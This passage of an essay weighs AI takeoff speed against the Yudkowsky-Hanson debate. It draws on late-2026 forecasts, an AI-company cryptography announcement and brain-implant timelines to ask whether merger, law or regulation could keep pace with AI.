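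AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. This is an early form of the loop Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves AI, although the companies still need people, chips and electricity to keep it going. They also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best system and everyone else's may be larger than the gap between public models.

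One result from unreleased models is consistent with both views. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. If only one company had made such a discovery, it might have had a dangerous advantage over the rest of the world. The independent discoveries suggest that neither company is far ahead of the other, and both told the US government before the public. But they are also withholding their methods, as they should. Hanson counted on leaks of information to keep competitors close together, and the reasons for preventing leaks get stronger as AI becomes more dangerous.

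A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader is improving. A company six months ahead of its rival has about 1.4 times the rival's capability if AI capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. The number of competitors today is therefore only moderate evidence about how many there would be in a very rapid takeoff. A rival that received the leader's improvements quickly enough could still keep up, but a government trying to regulate both would have very little time.

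Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could surpass human experts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

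Merger looks late on either forecast. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will surpass human experts while brain implants are still mainly a way for paralysed people to use a computer. Erdil's median date is about fourteen years away. Around then, if everything in Neuralink's plans went well, implants would have as many electrodes as there are fibres connecting the brain's two halves. People might still merge afterwards with AI's help, but the separate AI would already exist, and people would rely on its values or on the law to keep them safe while they caught up.

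Law has a better chance of adapting in time, because much of it exists already. Erdil's forecast would leave time to extend liability to AI developers, require insurance and spread ownership of AI companies more widely, as Hanson recommends. It would also leave time for several elections if voters wanted something different. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, humans would enter the takeoff with roughly today's laws and distribution of property, and most people own almost none of the capital they would need for the comfortable retirement Hanson describes.

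The forecast for 2027 depends on nobody deliberately slowing AI very much. A slowdown would give interfaces time to catch up and legislators time to act, but it would help alignment researchers as well. It would also need the kind of central authority that Hanson distrusts.
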